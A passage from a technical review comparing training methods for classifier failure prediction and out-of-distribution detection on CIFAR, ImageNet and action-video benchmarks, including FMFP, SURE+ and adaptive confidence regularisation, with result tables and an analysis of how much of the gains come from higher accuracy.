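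Logit normalisation did improve OOD detection, raising AUROC averaged over six OOD datasets by 4 to 5 points over standard training on CIFAR-10 and by 5 to 9 points on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss in failure prediction to lower confidence on correctly classified ID images, which brings it closer to the confidence on misclassified ones. For outlier exposure, they argue that learning to tell ID images from outliers narrows the range of all ID confidences.

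### Learning from mistakes when there are few of them

ConfidNet, a method made for failure prediction, trains a second network to estimate the classifier's probability for the correct class. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat 84% for Siamese and 11% for Persian. The second network's target is 84% if the cat is a Siamese and 11% if it is a Persian.

When the classifier is right, the target is the MSP. The second network can therefore learn something beyond the MSP only from misclassified training images, and modern networks make almost no mistakes on their training data. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors. Training the second network on held-out images would provide more errors, but would leave fewer images for training the classifier.

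The correctness ranking loss finds a substitute for training errors in the course of training itself. For each training image $i$, it keeps a record of $c_i$, the share of checks so far in which the network classified the image correctly. An image that the network kept getting wrong early on has a low $c_i$, even if the network gets it right by the end. For a pair of images with $c_i > c_j$, the extra loss is

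$$\max\big(0,\; (c_i - c_j) - (\kappa_i - \kappa_j)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ is the network's confidence, for example its MSP. If the network was right on one image in 90% of checks and on another in 60%, their confidences must differ by at least 0.3 to avoid a penalty. With MSPs of 0.95 and 0.85, the penalty is 0.2. This loss pushes apart easy and hard ID images, as a stand-in for right and wrong answers on new ones.

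With ResNet110, it raised AUROC for failure prediction from 90.1% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.9% to 86.6% on CIFAR-100. It was less useful when some classes had far fewer training images than others. When Zhu and colleagues added it to three methods for training on such data, AURC got worse in five of the six comparisons across two datasets. They suggest that the network learns rare classes poorly and gives them low confidence even when its answer is right.

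Like outlier exposure, OpenMix trains on outliers, but it adds a reject class to the classifier and blends the outliers with ordinary training images. The blended images fall between a known class and the reject class, so they are closer than pure outliers to the doubtful cases the network will meet on ID data. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix had a higher AUROC for failure prediction than standard training with all three networks (85.8%, 89.1% and 87.5%), whereas outlier exposure had lowered it. OpenMix also raised accuracy, by 1.9 points with WideResNet. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well OpenMix detects OOD inputs.

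### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues found that failure prediction can get worse late in training. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising while AUROC for failure prediction fell. Stopping early would preserve the AUROC, but the classifier would be much less accurate.

Their remedy, FMFP (Flat Minima for Failure Prediction), changes how training searches for parameters and leaves the data and the loss function as they were. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little. FMFP combines two existing ways of finding one. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first takes a small step of length $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and computes the update from there:

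$$\hat{\epsilon} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta + \hat{\epsilon})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead averages the parameters the network passes through in the later part of training.

The link between flat minima and confidence is a conjecture. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one, which suggests that when the classifier is right, its chosen class scores well above the others. Zhu and colleagues also use a theorem whose upper bound on the loss on new data is lower for flatter minima. They conclude that the classifier comes closer to the true class probabilities and so should improve on both tasks. But lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a better ranking of inputs, particularly OOD inputs, which the theorem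 doesn't cover.

The failure prediction results are consistent with the conjecture. FMFP raised ResNet110's AUROC from 90.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.9% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted images, averaged over 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, AUROC rose from 79.9% to 85.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 77.4% to 80.6% for CIFAR-100. SAM and SWA each provided much of the benefit alone, and for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, SAM alone was slightly better than the two combined.

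FMFP improved OOD detection on all three CIFAR-10 networks, raising AUROC by 3 to 4 points. The results on CIFAR-100 were less favorable. The table gives AUROC in percent for both tasks, with OOD detection averaged over six datasets.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Task | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Failure prediction | 84.9 | 88.5 | 86.2 |
| Correctness ranking | Failure prediction | 86.6 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
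| FMFP | Failure prediction | **87.4** | **89.9** | **87.8** |
| Standard | OOD detection | **74.2** | 78.0 | **76.8** |
| Correctness ranking | OOD detection | 72.7 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| FMFP | OOD detection | 72.9 | **81.5** | 71.3 |

FMFP made OOD detection worse in two of the three networks, by more than five points for DenseNet. Using energy instead of MSP raised the FMFP figures to 80.2%, 88.5% and 79.8%, although DenseNet did slightly better with standard training and energy, at 80.9%. Energy is usually worse than MSP at predicting failures, so a system would do best to use MSP for failure prediction and energy for OOD detection.

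The gains in failure prediction came with different amounts of extra accuracy. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, FMFP left accuracy almost unchanged (94.3% to 94.4%) but cut AURC, multiplied by 1,000, from 9.5 to 5.3. Nearly all of that must come from a better ranking. A comparison with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, using the older network VGG-16, is a different matter:

| Method | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
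| Standard training | 85.9% | 113 |
| ConfidNet | 87.2% | 108 |
| FMFP | 87.5% | 73 |

FMFP is only slightly better than ConfidNet on AUROC but much better on AURC. Zhu and colleagues took the first two rows from the ConfidNet study and trained the FMFP model themselves. They don't give the accuracies, but these can be estimated from the AURC of a perfect ranking, which depends only on accuracy and equals AURC minus excess AURC. The estimates are about 67% for the first two rows and 74% for FMFP, so most of FMFP's apparent advantage over ConfidNet comes from a more accurate classifier.

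### SURE and SURE+

SURE, an earlier training recipe for failure prediction, combines SAM, SWA and the correctness ranking loss with two more parts. One is RegMixup, which trains the network on ordinary images and also on blends of two of them:

$$\tilde{x} = \kappa x + (1-\kappa)x'$$

The loss weights the two labels in the proportions of the blend, so the network should assign about half the probability to each class for an even blend of a Siamese and a Persian. The proportion $\kappa$ is random but usually between 30% and 70%. The other part is a cosine classifier, which computes logits from the angle between the features and each class's weights and ignores their lengths.

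In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues tested SURE on OOD inputs as well. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it cut AURC for failure prediction from 61.6 to 44.6 (multiplied by 1,000), but AUROC for detecting far OOD images fell from 79.3% to 74.2%. They then revised the recipe to serve both tasks and named the result SURE+. It differs from SURE in four ways:

- It drops the correctness ranking loss and the cosine classifier.
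- A running average of the parameters that favours recent values replaces SWA. After training, one more pass over the training images recalculates the averages that the network's normalisation layers rely on, because the old ones belong to different parameters.
- A variant of SAM minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the shifted parameters.
- A new loss term, RegPixMix, trains the network on images mixed up to four times with textures or altered copies of themselves.

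RegPixMix uses extra images, as outlier exposure does, but outlier exposure trains the network to be less confident on them, while RegPixMix mixes them into the training images and keeps the original labels. A photo of a Siamese cat mixed with a texture is still labelled Siamese, so the network learns to give the same answer despite the distortion.

SURE+ improved performance on both tasks. AURC for failure prediction fell to 39.4, and AUROC for OOD detection rose from 80.8% to 82.1% on near images and from 79.3% to 83.0% on far ones. With MSP used for both scores, DS-F1 (the best F1 from any pair of thresholds) rose from 67.4% to 70.7% with near images and from 57.0% to 61.4% with far ones. Accuracy also rose, from 77.3% to 81.7%.

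### How much of the gain comes from accuracy

A more accurate classifier has more right answers to accept, so its F1 would rise even if its scores separated the groups no better than before. Suppose the system goes on accepting the same share of right answers and the same number of inputs that it should reject. If accuracy increases by a factor $k$, the new F1 is

$$F_1' = \frac{2kF_1}{2 + (k-1)F_1}$$

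For SURE+, $k$ is 81.66/77.32, or 1.056. The next table compares the measured DS-F1 with this estimate for several stages between standard training and SURE+. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Near: measured | Near: from accuracy alone | Far: measured | Far: from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.32 | 67.42 | | 57.03 | |
| SURE | 80.55 | 68.07 | 69.3 | 53.09 | 58.7 |
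| SURE without cosine classifier and ranking loss | 80.68 | 69.03 | 69.3 | 57.56 | 58.8 |
| SURE+ without RegPixMix | 80.79 | 69.41 | 69.4 | 57.05 | 58.8 |
| SURE+ | 81.66 | 70.67 | 69.9 | 61.35 | 59.3 |

By this estimate, accuracy accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain on near OOD images and half of the gain on far ones. Before RegPixMix was added, it accounted for the whole gain on near images. At that stage, accuracy had risen by 3.5 points, but DS-F1 on far images had hardly changed because OOD detection had become worse. AUROC for far images was 77.2%, two points lower than with standard training.

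The measured results exceed the estimates only with RegPixMix. Li and colleagues say that removing any single component noticeably weakens SURE+, but on far images the new averaging and the new version of SAM together lowered DS-F1 slightly. PixMix, the method behind RegPixMix, also did not improve DS-F1 on far images when they used it alone (57.06%), so its value seems to depend on the other components.

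The estimate is for joint rejection. For failure prediction alone, the normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, falls from about 0.17 with standard training to 0.13 with SURE+. SURE+ therefore improves the MSP's ranking of errors, as well as reducing their number.

Li and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning a large pretrained transformer, DINOv3 ViT-L/16, on ImageNet. SURE+ raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5%, and DS-F1 from 75.4% to 77.1% on near-OOD images and from 84.4% to 86.2% on far-OOD images. By the same formula, higher accuracy accounts for about half of each DS-F1 gain. The original SURE also improved far-OOD detection in this test, so the harm it did on CIFAR-100 does not occur in every setting.

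Changing the score without changing the training achieved much of this improvement. The transformer with standard fine-tuning reached a DS-F1 of 76.8% and 85.3% with ReAct as a second score beside MSP, compared with 78.0% and 87.1% for SURE+ combined with ReAct.

However, the best second score can change with the training method. Krumpl and colleagues found that many of the 21 detectors they tested worked well on networks with standard training but worse on networks trained in other ways. Detectors that used more of the network's internal values were less affected. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results on far images, adding OpenMax to MSP raised DS-F1 by 0.1 points after standard training and by 5.2 points after training with CutMix. Adding ReAct instead helped only after standard training.

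### Models that combine several kinds of input

Two recent failure prediction methods are designed for models that take more than still images as input. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on prompt learning, which adapts a vision-language model by adjusting the text that represents each class. Ordinary prompt learning uses cross-entropy to improve accuracy, which doesn't necessarily help the model identify outliers. The new method adds artificial features and a loss that pushes them away from the class prompts. With ImageNet as the ID data and four OOD datasets, the paper reports an FPR95 4.48% lower and an AUROC 0.64% higher.

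Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied classifiers that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. A separate branch makes a prediction from each input, and another classifier makes a combined prediction from the features of both branches. The combined prediction was less confident than one of the branch predictions considerably more often in misclassified examples than in correctly classified ones. A likely reason is that the two inputs conflict.

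Their method penalises such drops in confidence. With branch confidences $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ and combined confidence $\kappa$, the extra loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0, \kappa_1 - \kappa) + \max(0, \kappa_2 - \kappa)\big]$$

If the video branch is 90% confident, the flow branch 60% and the combination 70%, the penalty is 0.1. Liu and colleagues argue that the network will learn to lower the confidence of an unreliable branch. Under this formula, however, the network could equally avoid the penalty by raising the combined confidence, which would be bad when the answer is wrong.

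A second component creates artificial failures by swapping some features between the two branches. The training label is split between the original class and an extra outlier class, with the outlier share proportional to the number of features swapped. With the usual settings, swapping 64 features makes the label 75% original class and 25% outlier. As in OpenMix, the examples range from slightly to severely corrupted, but they require no outside data. In use, the system ignores the outlier class and scores inputs by their MSP over the real classes.

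On HMDB51, a dataset of short action clips, AUROC for failure prediction was 88.3% with standard training, 90.3% with the confidence penalty, 90.6% with feature swapping and 92.0% with both. Keeping the penalty but replacing the swaps with random zeros still gave 91.2%, so part of the benefit comes simply from corrupting the features. Accuracy rose by one point.

The method also improved OOD detection. The average AUROC of MSP over four OOD datasets rose from 90.1% to 93.5%. The energy score's AUROC rose on three of the four but fell from 97.7% to 96.6% on kitchen videos.

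For joint rejection, Liu and colleagues mixed HMDB51 with clips from one other dataset, HAC:

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 39.4% | 86.2% |
| Mixup | 95.4% | 24.9% | 84.7% |
| Correctness ranking | 94.1% | 32.3% | 85.8% |
| Adaptive confidence regularisation | **96.8%** | **20.5%** | **87.2%** |

Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, comes second in this test despite lower accuracy and a slightly lower AUROC for failure prediction than standard training. Its advantage must come from rejecting more of the HAC clips, and could disappear if the test mixture contained fewer of them.
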